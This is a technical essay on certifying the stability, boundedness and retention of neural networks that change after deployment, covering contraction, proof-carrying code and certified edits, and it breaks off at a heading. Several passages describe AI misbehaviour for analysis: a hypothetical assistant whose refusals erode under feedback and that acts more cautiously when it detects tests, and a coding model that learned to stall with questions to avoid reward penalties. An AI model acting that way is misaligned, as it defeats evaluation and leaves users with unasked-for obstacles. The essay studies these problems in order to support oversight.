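# Certificates of stability for neural networks that change while in use

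## Networks that change while in use, and three meanings of stability

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. Developers usually set these constants once, by training, and leave them fixed while the network is in use. Some networks keep changing after deployment, because new data alter the constants or a program adds and removes parts. A certificate of stability is a record attached to such a network, or to one change in it, that lets a checker confirm a stated property without trusting whoever produced the record. The word "stability" covers at least three different properties, and a network can have one without the others.

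### Weights, units, layers and how they change

The smallest working part of a network is the unit. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a constant called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Units that take the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Hahn and Raghavan (2026), in *The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning*, write a network of d layers as the composition f_d ∘ … ∘ f_1, where each layer depends on its weights w and its architecture ψ (the number of units, the function each one applies and other design choices), either of which can change.

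A weight update changes w. Ordinary training calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error on the new data, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. A structural edit changes ψ by adding units, removing ("pruning") them, or rewiring the connections. Hahn and Raghavan search for a better number of units for each new task, then transfer the old weights to matrices of a different size. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a periodic offline phase that switches on new parameters and copies recently acquired knowledge into them. *SoftModel* (2026) describes a network that grows its own connections while in use.

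One structural edit is to add a feedback loop, which carries the output of a unit back to its own input or to an earlier layer, so that the network's next state depends on its previous one. Without loops, the calculation ends once numbers have passed through each layer, but a loop can keep it running indefinitely, and it may never settle.

### When a loop settles

As a simple example, a single unit takes its own output as input. At each step it halves its value x and adds 1, so x becomes 0.5x + 1. Starting from 0, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.9375, and after ten steps x is about 1.998. Starting from 10, they are 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25. Both sequences approach 2, which the update leaves unchanged because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. A value that a function returns unchanged is called a fixed point of the function, and applying the function repeatedly to approach a fixed point is called fixed-point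 iteration.

The values settle because the function's Lipschitz constant is below 1. This constant is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs, or the smallest number L for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for every x and y. For 0.5x + 1, the added 1 cancels in f(x) − f(y), so L is 0.5. The distance to the fixed point therefore halves at each step from any starting point, and is 0.5ⁿ times the starting distance after n steps. A function with L below 1 is called a contraction. The existence of a fixed point does not guarantee that the loop will reach it. With a multiplier of 1.5, the fixed point is −2, but distances grow by half at each step, so from 0 the values run 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 and on without limit.

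The Lipschitz constant is also useful for networks without loops, where it bounds how much a small change in the input can change the output. For a stack of layers, it is at most the product of the layers' constants, so two layers with constants 2 and 3 can enlarge a difference at most sixfold.

### Settling, boundedness and retention

Settling, in the sense of the last example, is a property of one version of a network. While the weights and structure are fixed, the computation approaches a steady state, or at least its values do not grow without bound. Boundedness is a property of the whole series of versions, and means that the weights and the size of the network stay within fixed limits however many changes accumulate. Retention means that after a change, the network's behaviour still meets a stated standard on earlier tasks.

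In research on continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another, "stability" commonly means retention. *Unlocking [CLS] Features for Continual Post-Training* describes a trade-off between stability and plasticity in which too much plasticity leads to forgetting and too much stability hinders adaptation. The phrase "too much stability" would be odd if stability meant settling.

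The one-unit loop shows that one can hold without the other. Suppose the unit also receives an input u through a weight w, so that x becomes 0.5x + wu. It settles at 2wu for every choice of w, because the multiplier on x is still 0.5. With w = 1, the unit correctly performs an earlier task, which is to answer 2 when the input is 1. It is then trained on new data in which the correct answer for the input 2 is 12. Training moves w to 3, which gives the new answer. But the unit now settles at 6 instead of 2 when given the old input, so it fails the earlier task, even though it still settles as fast and as surely as before, with the same Lipschitz constant of 0.5 in x.

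This is a toy case of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data causes a large loss of earlier abilities. Researchers have studied it since McCloskey and Cohen's work on small networks in 1989. Hahn and Raghavan explain it using parameter space, where each point is one complete setting of the weights. Each task has a region where its error is acceptable. Training on the second task starts at the centre of the first task's region, which is the best setting for that task, and moves toward the second region. If it stops where the two overlap, the error on both tasks is acceptable. In the toy case, if answers may be off by 0.5, w must be between 0.75 and 1.25 for the old task and between 2.875 and 3.125 for the new one, so the regions do not overlap.

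A structural edit can create one. Give the unit an adjustable constant b, so that x becomes 0.5x + wu + b and settles at 2(wu + b). With w = 5 and b = −4, it settles at 2 for input 1 and at 12 for input 2. Hahn and Raghavan argue for this kind of remedy generally. They cite a theorem of Chakraborty and Raghavan (2025), which they state informally: if every task brings some change and the number of weight updates per task is fixed, a network of fixed architecture becomes steadily worse at representing its tasks as they accumulate. They report that changing the architecture along with the weights improved performance by up to two orders of magnitude over fixed architectures.

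But even when a network has room for both tasks, training may not find a solution that fits both. Ordinary gradient training on the new example alone, from w = 1 and b = 0, ends at w = 2.6 and b = 0.8. The old input then gives 6.8, which is further from its target than before. The old task therefore has to stay in the objective. Hahn and Raghavan's formulation keeps it there by minimising the sum of the errors on all tasks so far. The simplest way to compute that sum is to store old data and replay it.

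Other changes to the same unit give other combinations. Each row below starts from w = 1 and b = 0. Retention means that the answer to the input 1 is still 2.

| Change | Each version settles | Weights stay bounded | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| w rises to 3, once | yes | yes | no |
| w rises by 1 at every update, without end | yes | no | no |
| w rises by 1 and b falls by 1 at every update, without end | yes | no | yes |
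| The multiplier on x rises from 0.5 to 1.5, once | no | yes | no |

The row where w and b move in opposite directions is the misleading one. A test on the input 1 passes after every update, but retention holds only at that input. After a thousand updates, w is 1,001 and b is −1,000, and raising the input from 1 to 1.001 moves the answer from 2 to about 4.

In language models too, limiting the weights is a poor substitute for checking behaviour. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) examines fine-tuning methods that confine updates to directions meant to preserve earlier abilities. Over sequences of tasks, these constraints helped on average, but performance on some old tasks still fell. Replaying old data improved results substantially, by an amount that depended on which responses were replayed.

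Retention is judged by comparing two versions of a network, so a single score at the end cannot establish it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the same ability before the new learning, immediately after it, and again after a later controlled update. It prefers this short protocol to a long run with one final score. *Thomson* (2026), which discusses further training of an already capable model, likewise treats the change from the starting version as the quantity to measure, including in abilities that the training did not target.

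### Why a safety evaluation covers one version

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and outside bodies test the models before release. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains why learning during deployment undermines this testing. An evaluator tests a model M and writes a report, and the developer then deploys M. The report is useful to users because they get the same M that the evaluator tested. If the model learns from its users, it becomes M′, then M″, and so on, and the report describes none of these later models.

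Forgetting makes the problem worse, because a model that can lose old skills can also lose its refusals. Both are stored in the same weights that later learning alters, and no barrier protects the weights that matter for safety. The essay illustrates this with CodeBot, an invented coding assistant that updates on user feedback. When CodeBot refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. Updates that reward user satisfaction then teach CodeBot that users who object are usually legitimate, so its threshold for refusing drifts even though nobody has attacked it. CodeBot might also come to recognise the formal style of test questions and behave more cautiously under test than in use. More frequent testing may not fix this, because the model also learns from the tests.

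This argument, which is not backed by measurements, shows that an old test result does not automatically carry over to a changed model. Whether refusals actually erode, and how fast, depends on the size and direction of the updates. One remedy the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists is a drift bound, a rule that the deployed model must stay within some measurable distance of the evaluated one or be re-evaluated. If that distance is measured between weights, the rule guarantees boundedness, but an evaluator wants retention. In the toy unit, changing a single weight by 2 was enough to lose the old answer. A useful drift bound therefore needs a proven link between distance in weights and change in behaviour.

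Even retention does not guarantee safety. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* notes that a method for preserving behaviour can also preserve undesirable behaviour.

### How far deployed language models learn in late 2026

Deployed language models mostly do not change while in use, at least not in their weights. Google Research's post *The sleep framework* (27 October 2026) describes them as "largely static". The newest account, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 19 November 2026), still says that models are normally trained once, frozen and then deployed.

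In most deployed systems, the model's weights stay fixed and the material around the model changes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) distinguishes updates to a model's parameters from updates to its persistent "harness state", meaning the notes, files and other records that the surrounding software keeps between tasks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field largely treats continual learning as managing context, or choosing what text the model sees. This is partly for practical reasons. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), which pairs a frozen model with an external memory, updating weights requires training hardware and software, can cause catastrophic forgetting, and obliges the developer to repeat the evaluations and safety checks each time. An operator can also delete a harmful entry from an external memory,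 but no known method reliably removes a harmful pattern from weights.

The main exception is Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' reactions into rewards, uses these to adjust all the weights, and runs the new version against a set of tests. If it finds no significant regression, it deploys the new version. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of the model's edits that persisted in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

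Composer's behaviour also drifted under user feedback. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the team had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. Each version of Composer is still frozen while in use, so a test result applies to the version users have until it is replaced some hours later.

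Behrouz and colleagues go further than current practice with a sleep method that would move what a model learns in use into its long-term weights on a schedule. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* reports almost no loss on earlier languages when the model learned to translate new ones one after another, and says the method may or may not be released.

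Fan and colleagues had models edit their own weights without any training. Each model received its weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and up to 20 test runs on itself, then chose the new values by reasoning. One tool replaces a weight matrix W with W − αuuᵀW, which reduces W's output along a chosen direction u by the fraction α. The best edit by a 27-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points. A 9-billion-parameter model of the same family submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy on a set of 200 problems from 47.5% to 0.0%, although it had run 18 tests of its edits.

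The larger model got its best results when Fan and colleagues added a check on reserved problems before the model chose whether to submit. It withdrew in five of the first eight such sessions, and the version in use never got worse on the unseen problems. But every session started from the original weights, so the eight sessions do not show what happens when each edit builds on the one before.

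## What a certificate proves that a test cannot

Fan and colleagues tested their edited models on problems they had set aside. Such a test only shows how a model did on the problems someone chose. A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, but anyone who receives one from a developer needs a way to check that it is correct. Computer scientists worked out how to check such proofs for ordinary programs in the 1990s.

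### Programs that arrive with a proof

Operating systems sometimes have to run code from sources they don't trust. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) dealt with packet filters, small programs that sort incoming network messages. Each filter came with a proof that it was safe to run inside the operating system's core. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) set out the general method.

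The consumer, who will run the program, publishes a safety policy that lists the operations a program may perform and the conditions for each. For example, a program may read only memory addresses it has a right to read. A fixed procedure computes a logical formula from the program and the policy. If the formula is true, the program is guaranteed to obey the policy. The program's producer finds a proof of the formula and ships it with the program. The consumer computes the formula again from the program it received, then checks the proof step by step. If the check succeeds, the consumer can run the program any number of times without monitoring it.

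Finding a proof can take long computation or human help, but checking one is quick and mechanical. For Necula and Lee's packet filters, checking took 1 to 3 milliseconds, once per program. The consumer has to trust the checker and the policy, but not the producer, the software that found the proof or the channel it came through. If somebody tampers with the program on the way and the check still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy.

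A checker is sound if the property holds whenever it accepts a proof. It is complete if every program with the property has some proof that the checker accepts. Soundness is easy to achieve on its own, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. In practice, designers keep soundness and give up some completeness, so a program whose proof is rejected may still be safe.

### A contradiction that anyone can check

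Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, applies the idea to neural networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. To prove that a network never breaks a rule on some region of inputs, the prover assumes that it does, and writes both this assumption and the network's calculation as a list of inequalities. If no numbers satisfy all the inequalities, the network never breaks the rule in that region.

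A Farkas certificate shows that a list of linear inequalities has no solution. It consists of one multiplier per inequality. For example, the pair (1, 1) is a certificate for x ≥ 2 and x ≤ 1. If we rewrite the first inequality as −x ≤ −2, multiply each inequality by 1 and add them, we get 0 ≤ −1. This is false, so no x satisfies both inequalities.

In general, the inequalities are Av ≤ b, where v holds the unknowns, and a certificate is a list of multipliers y with y ≥ 0, yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0. The check is sound because if some v satisfied the inequalities, then 0 = yᵀAv ≤ yᵀb < 0, which is impossible. It is also complete for linear inequalities with rational coefficients, because every such system without a solution has a certificate with rational multipliers. With d unknowns, at most d + 1 of the multipliers need to be nonzero.

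Gokavarapu gives an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two units, z₁ = max(0, x₁ − 3/4) and z₂ = max(0, x₂ − 3/4). Suppose someone claims that z₁ + z₂ can reach 7/12. Each unit's graph has a kink, so no single linear equation describes it, but it lies on or below the straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1/4 at x = 1. So z ≤ x/4 for each unit, and the following list refutes the claim.

| Inequality | Multiplier |
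|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 1 | 1/4 |
| x₂ ≤ 1 | 1/4 |
| z₁ − x₁/4 ≤ 0 | 1 |
| z₂ − x₂/4 ≤ 0 | 1 |
| −z₁ − z₂ ≤ −7/12 | 1 |

The left sides cancel and the right sides sum to 1/4 + 1/4 − 7/12 = −1/12. Gokavarapu prints the multipliers 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 for this list. With those, the left sides sum to −x₁/4 − x₂/4 instead of 0, so the paper's checker would reject the certificate, although the conclusion is true. A reader can find and fix this error without knowing how the author got the numbers.

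The checker has to confirm both that the inequalities contradict each other and that they follow from the network's weights and the stated region. If the inequalities do not describe the network, a contradiction between them proves nothing about it.

Replacing a kinked graph by a straight line keeps the method sound but makes it incomplete. If both inputs are at most 1/2, both units output exactly 0. But the prover can derive only z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1/4 from z ≤ x/4, so it cannot prove the true claim that the sum stays below 1/10. It can prove the claim by treating each unit's two cases, "input negative" and "input positive", separately, since the unit is exactly linear within each case. With N units, there may be 2ᴺ combinations of cases. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes how certificates for separate cases join into one proof,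 provided the cases cover the whole region. This procedure is always sound, but it is complete only if it is allowed to split cases exhaustively. Neither paper reports experiments, so it is an open question how large a network the scheme could handle.

### Why passing tests leave a gap

Developers sometimes edit a network to remove a harmful skill, then test whether the skill is gone. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) prove that such tests cannot establish that it is. They define a network as having the skill at an input if a certain output is positive there. An edit has removed the skill from a region of inputs if that output is zero or negative at every point in the region. The proof has four premises.

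1. The claim is about every point of a continuous region, such as all x from 0 to 1.
2. The tester tries finitely many inputs, so some interval between them contains no test.
3. A network's output can rise and fall inside that interval without changing anywhere else.
4. The tester sees only outputs and reaches a verdict from them by a fixed rule.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and three ReLU units are enough to make it true. Suppose the tests are at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the edited network outputs −1 everywhere. We can then add 100 × [r(x − 0.52) − 2r(x − 0.55) + r(x − 0.58)] to its output, where r is ReLU. This term is 0 up to x = 0.52, rises to 3 at 0.55, returns to 0 at 0.58 and stays there, because the slopes 100, −200 and 100 cancel. The new network still outputs −1 at all eleven tests, but it outputs 2 at 0.55, and the skill is present everywhere between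 0.53 and 0.57, where the output is positive.

The tester therefore has to pass both networks or fail both. Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help, because two networks that give the same answers lead the tester to the same next test. So a deterministic tester who sees only outputs and stops after finitely many of them either approves no edits or approves at least one that leaves the skill in place.

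The argument no longer holds if any one of its premises is dropped. If the number of possible inputs is finite, a tester can try them all, which amounts to a proof. A tester who picks inputs at random can bound the probability of a miss. A solver with access to the weights will find the three extra units. A proven limit on how steeply the output can change would also make ordinary testing sufficient. In the example, every input is within 0.05 of a test, so if the Lipschitz constant were at most 20, the output could rise by at most 1 above −1 and could never become positive. But that limit would have to come from the weights, since no finite set of tests can establish it.

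Uddin and colleagues built such a network with two inputs. It passed a grid of 40,401 tests and 300 random ones, but a solver then found an input where the skill survived, in a band 0.0006 wide. They also searched networks that they had trained in the ordinary way and then edited. They found no such cases among 160 networks with two or three inputs, and three among 160 with four or five. Each of the three had passed a full grid and 1,000 random tests. The surviving pockets were so small that none of 2 million random inputs fell into one. Pockets of this size would hardly matter if inputs arrived at random, but their smallness is a weaker protection against people who try to get round a model's refusals, because those people search for inputs that the evaluators missed.

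### Removing one skill and keeping another

For some small networks, Uddin and colleagues prove that after an edit one skill is absent and another is still present at every input in a region, which tests could not prove. The second skill's continued presence is retention in the strict sense, proved for a region of inputs instead of checked on a list of old test questions.

These certificates come from two kinds of prover. An exact solver turns the weights into fractions and either finds an input that breaks the claim or proves that none exists. It is sound and complete for ReLU networks, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of cases it has to split. Bound propagation carries upper and lower limits on every value from layer to layer. It never certifies a false claim, though it may fail to certify a true one, and it can handle the standard components of a transformer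 (the architecture behind language models) that the exact solver cannot express.

The skills are simple rules, such as detecting that a sequence contains more opening than closing quotation marks. The largest network that the exact solver handled was a simplified transformer only 8 numbers wide. In that network, switching off an attention head alone, or three other units alone, left the targeted skill working. Switching off all four provably removed it.

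Each result comes with a certified radius, which is how far the region can grow in every direction before the claim fails or the prover can no longer confirm it. Here the radius measures noise added to each token's embedding, the list of numbers a transformer converts the token into. In the small transformer, the removal of one skill holds up to a radius of 0.0156 for all token sequences of the fixed length. Preservation of the other skill holds up to about 0.0125, down from 0.0344 before the edit, so the edit made that skill more fragile.

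For a standard two-layer transformer, 64 numbers wide, bound propagation certified the removal claim up to 0.0091 and the two halves of the preservation claim up to 0.0079 and 0.0098. A search for counterexamples first found them at 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 respectively. For each claim, nobody knows whether it holds between the two figures.

Replacing one token with another moves the embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius of 0.0091. Radii this small therefore give no protection against a prompt with one word changed, and Uddin and colleagues do not claim that they do.

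The choice of edit also affects how well the other skill is preserved. "Steering" adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activity instead of switching units off. On a two-input network, switching units off left the other skill's radius at 0.0996, while one common form of steering cut it to 0.0656 at a high dose. On the small transformer, no dose of steering both removed the one skill and preserved the other.

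### Four grades of evidence

A claim about a changed network can rest on evidence of four grades.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observed run | The network behaved this way on these inputs, on this occasion | Whether anyone else would see the same |
| Reproducible measurement | Anyone who repeats the run on the same inputs gets the same figures | Every other input |
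| Statistical bound | With a stated confidence, failures are rarer than a stated rate among inputs drawn in a stated way | Where the remaining failures lie, and inputs from any other source |
| Proof over a region | No input in the region breaks the stated property | Inputs outside the region, and whether the property is the right one |

None of the 2 million random inputs hit a surviving pocket, so Uddin and colleagues can state with 95% confidence that each pocket fills less than 1.5 millionths of the input space. A smaller test is much weaker, since 1,000 random inputs would miss a pocket of that size at least 99.8% of the time. The statistical bound also assumes that the tester fixed the number of draws in advance, which anytime-valid tests do not require.

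Readers cannot tell a certificate's grade from the word "certificate" alone. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) divides a language model into its blocks (the repeated groups of layers), makes a stand-in for each block, and issues a certificate stating how closely the stand-in reproduces the original. The certificate records the errors on a set of prompts and cryptographic fingerprints of the files. A third party can reload the files, confirm the fingerprints and recompute the errors. For large models, a block typically counts as certified if the stand-in reproduces at least 94% of the tokens to within a small tolerance and a similar measure based on the model's loss reaches 90%.

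All of this is a reproducible measurement that a machine can check. For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the harder of the two prompt sets had ten prompts totalling 251 tokens. The stand-ins were copies of the original weights, so the errors came only from numerical differences between two ways of running the same calculation. Andric states that the certificates are empirical summaries and give no guarantee for unseen inputs. Even a sound checker that accepts one verifies only a statement about those 251 tokens.

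Andric also proves a general theorem, and a computer has checked the proof. If the stand-in for block i is never off by more than εᵢ, and block j has Lipschitz constant Lⱼ, then the output of the whole model is off by at most the sum of the εᵢ, each multiplied by the constants of all later blocks. The theorem requires εᵢ to hold for every input, but the certificates supply only a maximum measured over a few prompts, so they don't prove that this condition is met.

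Even if the condition held, the bound would be of little use here. The constants that Andric computed for TinyLlama's blocks run from about 160,000 to 600,000, so by the bound, one later block could turn an error of 0.002 into one of several hundred. The largest error observed anywhere was about 2.13.

The same tools can certify an edit. Andric scaled down part of one TinyLlama block to 33% of its strength. The edited model refused 3 of 12 harmful requests, up from none, and still answered the harmless ones. The certificate lets others confirm these figures on the same 24 prompts, with the same keyword-based method of identifying refusals, but it gives no information about how the model would respond to other harmful requests.

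### When each change carries its own proof

The certificates so far concern one network after one edit. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) attaches the proof to the change itself. In that paper, a "model" consists of equations for the physical surroundings, a program that limits which actions a machine may take, and a safety property; it is not a neural network. Each model comes with a proof that the program keeps the property true. A verification-preserving model update takes a model and its proof, and returns a changed model with a proof for it.

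For example, a car travelling at speed v with braking force B per unit of mass needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop, so the safety proof requires that the gap to the obstacle always exceed this distance. At 20 metres per second and B = 5, the gap must exceed 40 metres. If measurements later put B at 4, the update substitutes the new value in the equations, the control program and the proof at once, and the required gap becomes 50 metres. A proof checker can then check the new proof as it did the old one. Other updates in Fulton and Platzer's library add noise to the car's controls or make a stationary obstacle move, and change the proof to match. People wrote these update rules in advance, whereas a Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful, would have to find its own.

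While the machine runs, it keeps a set of candidate models and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. It drops any candidate that an observation contradicts. Fulton and Platzer prove that the machine never reaches an unsafe state if one of the original candidates is accurate and if, at every step, at least one action is safe under all the candidates that remain.

The theorem sets no condition on how the machine chooses among the permitted actions, so a neural network could make the choice and change its weights at every step, and the guarantee would cover every version of it. In simulated trials of a car's cruise control over 1,000 training runs, the method caused no safety violations and avoided 204 crashes that occurred under an earlier method with a single model. Fulton and Platzer had translated the safety checks by hand for these trials, so the theorem does not strictly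 extend to the program that ran. The guarantee also does not cover retention, so a learner limited to the permitted actions can forget how to drive well while still avoiding collisions.

### The doubt that moves to the specification

One objection to all of these methods is that a proof only replaces doubt about the network with doubt about the proof's assumptions. The formal property might not capture what "safe" was supposed to mean, or, with Fulton and Platzer, none of the candidate models might be accurate. Necula accepts this for ordinary programs, where the consumer still has to trust the safety policy.

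One of Uddin and colleagues' own results justifies the doubt. They consider two definitions of a "removed" skill. Under the weaker one, the skill's output never rises above the threshold. Under the stronger one, the output does not depend on the forbidden input at all. In a toy network whose skills they had deliberately entangled, the edit provably met the weaker definition, but changing the forbidden input could still shift the output by up to 10, compared with 63 before the edit. A user who wanted the network to ignore that input would therefore have a valid proof of the wrong property.

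A certificate's specification may be wrong, but so may the standard used in testing, since someone has to decide which outputs count as a pass. Testing also leaves the inputs between tests unchecked. A written specification can stay the same while the network changes. Each new version needs a new proof, but people have to debate only once whether the braking rule is right.

This defence works where a specification exists, but many harmful abilities have none. Every skill that Uddin and colleagues certify has a rule that decides whether an output is correct. People disagree about whether an answer gives real help to an attacker, and Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not carry over to dangerous capabilities until someone supplies a procedure for deciding this. A tester can at least ask human judges to assess disputed answers one at a time. Their judgments are weaker evidence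 than a proof would be, but a tester can collect them for the refusals of a coding assistant that learns from its users.

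## Spectral radius, spectral norm and contraction

Whether a feedback loop settles can be specified exactly, unlike whether an answer is harmful. Engineers often test for it with one number computed from the weights, such as the spectral radius or the spectral norm. These two numbers are sometimes equal, but in a network with ordinary activation functions (the simple functions, such as ReLU, that units apply to their weighted sums), only the norm of the two gives a sound test. Both describe a network with fixed weights, so showing that a network stays stable through a sequence of edits requires a further argument.

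### Banach's fixed-point theorem

*Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation* (Bullo, Coogan and colleagues) traces the study of contracting systems back to Stefan Banach. His theorem applies to a function f that maps a closed set of states into itself and is a contraction on that set, with Lipschitz constant L. A closed set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points. The distance between two states x and y is now ‖x − y‖, where ‖·‖ is a fixed norm, or way of measuring length. Under these conditions, f has exactly one fixed point x* in the set, and fixed-point iteration converges to it from every starting point in the set.

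The proof also gives an error bound. Let the iteration run x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and let d be the length of its first step, ‖x₁ − x₀‖. Each later step is at most L times as long as the one before it. After n steps, the distance still to travel is therefore at most

Lⁿd + Lⁿ⁺¹d + Lⁿ⁺²d + … = Lⁿd / (1 − L).

This total tends to zero as n grows, so the states converge to a limit, which is a fixed point because f is continuous. If p and q are both fixed points, then ‖p − q‖ = ‖f(p) − f(q)‖ ≤ L‖p − q‖. Since L < 1, the distance ‖p − q‖ must be zero, so there is only one fixed point.

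After n steps, the error satisfies ‖xₙ − x*‖ ≤ Lⁿd / (1 − L), where d is the length of the first step. Computing this bound requires L and d but not x*. For the loop 0.5x + 1 started at 0, d is 1 and the bound after ten steps is 0.00195, which is also the true error. The same argument applied to the latest step gives ‖xₙ − x*‖ ≤ L/(1 − L) × ‖xₙ − xₙ₋₁‖. A loop whose steps have become very small may therefore still be far from its fixed point. With L = 0.99, the error after a last step of 0.001 can be as large as 0.099.

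The shrinking factor must be a fixed number below 1. On the numbers from 1 upwards, the function x + 1/x brings any two inputs closer together, but the factor approaches 1 as the inputs grow. Applying the function repeatedly, starting from 1, gives 2, 2.5, 2.9 and so on, and the values grow without limit.

### Eigenvalues and worst-case stretching

A linear loop replaces x with Wx + b at each step, where W is a square matrix of weights and b is a constant input. An eigenvalue of W is a number λ such that Wv = λv for some nonzero vector v. The spectral radius of W is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The spectral norm, written ‖W‖, is the largest value of ‖Wx‖ / ‖x‖ over all nonzero vectors x, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of x. The spectral norm is never smaller than the spectral radius.

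A linear loop settles from every start exactly when its spectral radius is below 1. But it may first move a long way in the wrong direction. Consider

W = [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]],

where the inner brackets are the rows. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the radius is 0.5. With b = 0, a start at (0, 1) leads to (10, 0.5), (10, 0.25), (7.5, 0.125) and (5, 0.0625). The state grows tenfold in one step and is shorter than at the start only from the eighth step onwards. In general, Wⁿ = 0.5ⁿ × [[1, 20n], [0, 1]]. The factor 0.5ⁿ wins in the end, but 20n dominates early on.

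The spectral norm of this matrix is about 10.02, so the first step can increase distances by up to that factor. If the norm were below 1, every step would shrink every distance, and Banach's theorem would apply with L = ‖W‖.

Near a fixed point, a smooth nonlinear network behaves almost like a linear one whose matrix is the Jacobian, which lists how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. If the Jacobian's spectral radius at the fixed point is below 1, the network settles to that point from any starting state close enough to it. The test does not show how close the starting state must be, and a transient that increases the deviation tenfold can carry the state out of the region where the linear approximation holds.

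*Network-Optimised Spiking Neural Network for Event-Driven Networking* (Bilal, 2025) derives a local threshold of this kind in continuous time, for units that model queues in a communication network. The coupling strength times the spectral radius of the connection matrix must stay below a limit set by how fast the queues drain. This local formula erred in both directions. In simulations of 250 nodes, delays on the links made oscillations start at weaker coupling. Nodes connected in a chain stayed stable at couplings well above the predicted threshold.

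The spectral radius and spectral norm of a symmetric matrix (one that equals its own transpose) are equal, so a proof may use either. *Lock-in EP* (2026), on training hardware made of coupled oscillators, uses the spectral radius legitimately for this reason. Its contraction constant is (ρ/μ) × 2cos(π/(L+1)), where L is the number of layers, ρ scales with the weights and μ is the smallest signal that drives any oscillator. The factor 2cos(π/(L+1)) is the spectral radius of a symmetric matrix that records which layers are adjacent. It is below 2 for any number of layers, so ρ/μ < 1/2 always makes the constant less than 1. But the lemma covers only a closed set of states that the update maps into itself and on which every driving signal is at least μ. A user of the certificate has to establish both conditions and compute the constant.

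### A spectral radius of zero and a state that doubles

Outside such special cases, a small spectral radius proves nothing about whether a ReLU network settles. Take

W = [[2, 4], [−1, −2]],

and let x become ReLU(Wx). Both eigenvalues of W are 0, the smallest possible spectral radius. Without the ReLU, the loop would reach zero from any start in two steps, because W² = 0. From (1, 0), for example, it would go to (2, −1) and then to (0, 0).

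With the ReLU, the −1 becomes 0 before the next step, so the state goes from (1, 0) to (2, 0), (4, 0), (8, 0) and keeps doubling. The linear loop settled only because the second unit's negative value cancelled the first unit's positive one, and the ReLU removes negative values. A stricter limit on the spectral radius would not fix the test, because this network's radius is already 0.

The spectral norm of W is 5. To see why a norm can be used where a radius cannot, follow the difference between two states x and y through one step with the same input u and an activation function φ:

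‖φ(Wx + u) − φ(Wy + u)‖ ≤ L_φ‖Wx − Wy‖ ≤ L_φ‖W‖‖x − y‖.

Here L_φ is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function. The input cancels, the matrix scales the remaining difference by a factor of at most ‖W‖, and the activation function scales it by a factor of at most L_φ. So if L_φ‖W‖ is below 1, the step is a contraction and Banach's theorem applies. For ReLU and tanh, L_φ is 1, so the condition becomes ‖W‖ < 1, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm.

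This condition covers every starting state, every constant input and every activation function with the stated Lipschitz constant, but only one W. The value used for ‖W‖ must not be an underestimate. The counterexample, whose norm is 5, correctly fails the test.

### Echo states

The inequality also holds when the input changes over time, if both copies of the network receive the same inputs. Their states then get closer at every step, until the state depends only on the history of inputs, not on where the network started. Herbert Jaeger called this the echo state property in a 2001 report.

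*RNNs of RNNs* (Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine, 2021) traces the history of the norm condition for recurrent networks, which are networks with feedback loops. Jaeger's version required a spectral norm below 1. Buehner and Young relaxed it in 2006 by giving each unit its own weight in the measure of length. Miller and Hardt rediscovered Jaeger's version in machine learning in 2018, and Revay and Manchester generalised it again in 2020. The paper extends the weighted condition to networks that change continuously instead of in steps.

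The spectral radius cannot replace the norm for either tanh or ReLU, although it is smaller and would leave more room for useful weights. A counterexample for the tanh activation function uses the same W, with spectral radius 0, and the constant input (4, −10), with the second unit starting at −1. The input of −10 holds that unit almost exactly at −1, so the first unit's value x₁ becomes tanh(2x₁ − 4 + 4) = tanh(2x₁) at each step. It settles at about 0.96 if it starts at 0.1, and at about −0.96 if it starts at −0.1. All the values stay bounded and the network settles each time, but its final state depends on its starting state, so it lacks the echo state property.

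### Certificates with a weight for each unit

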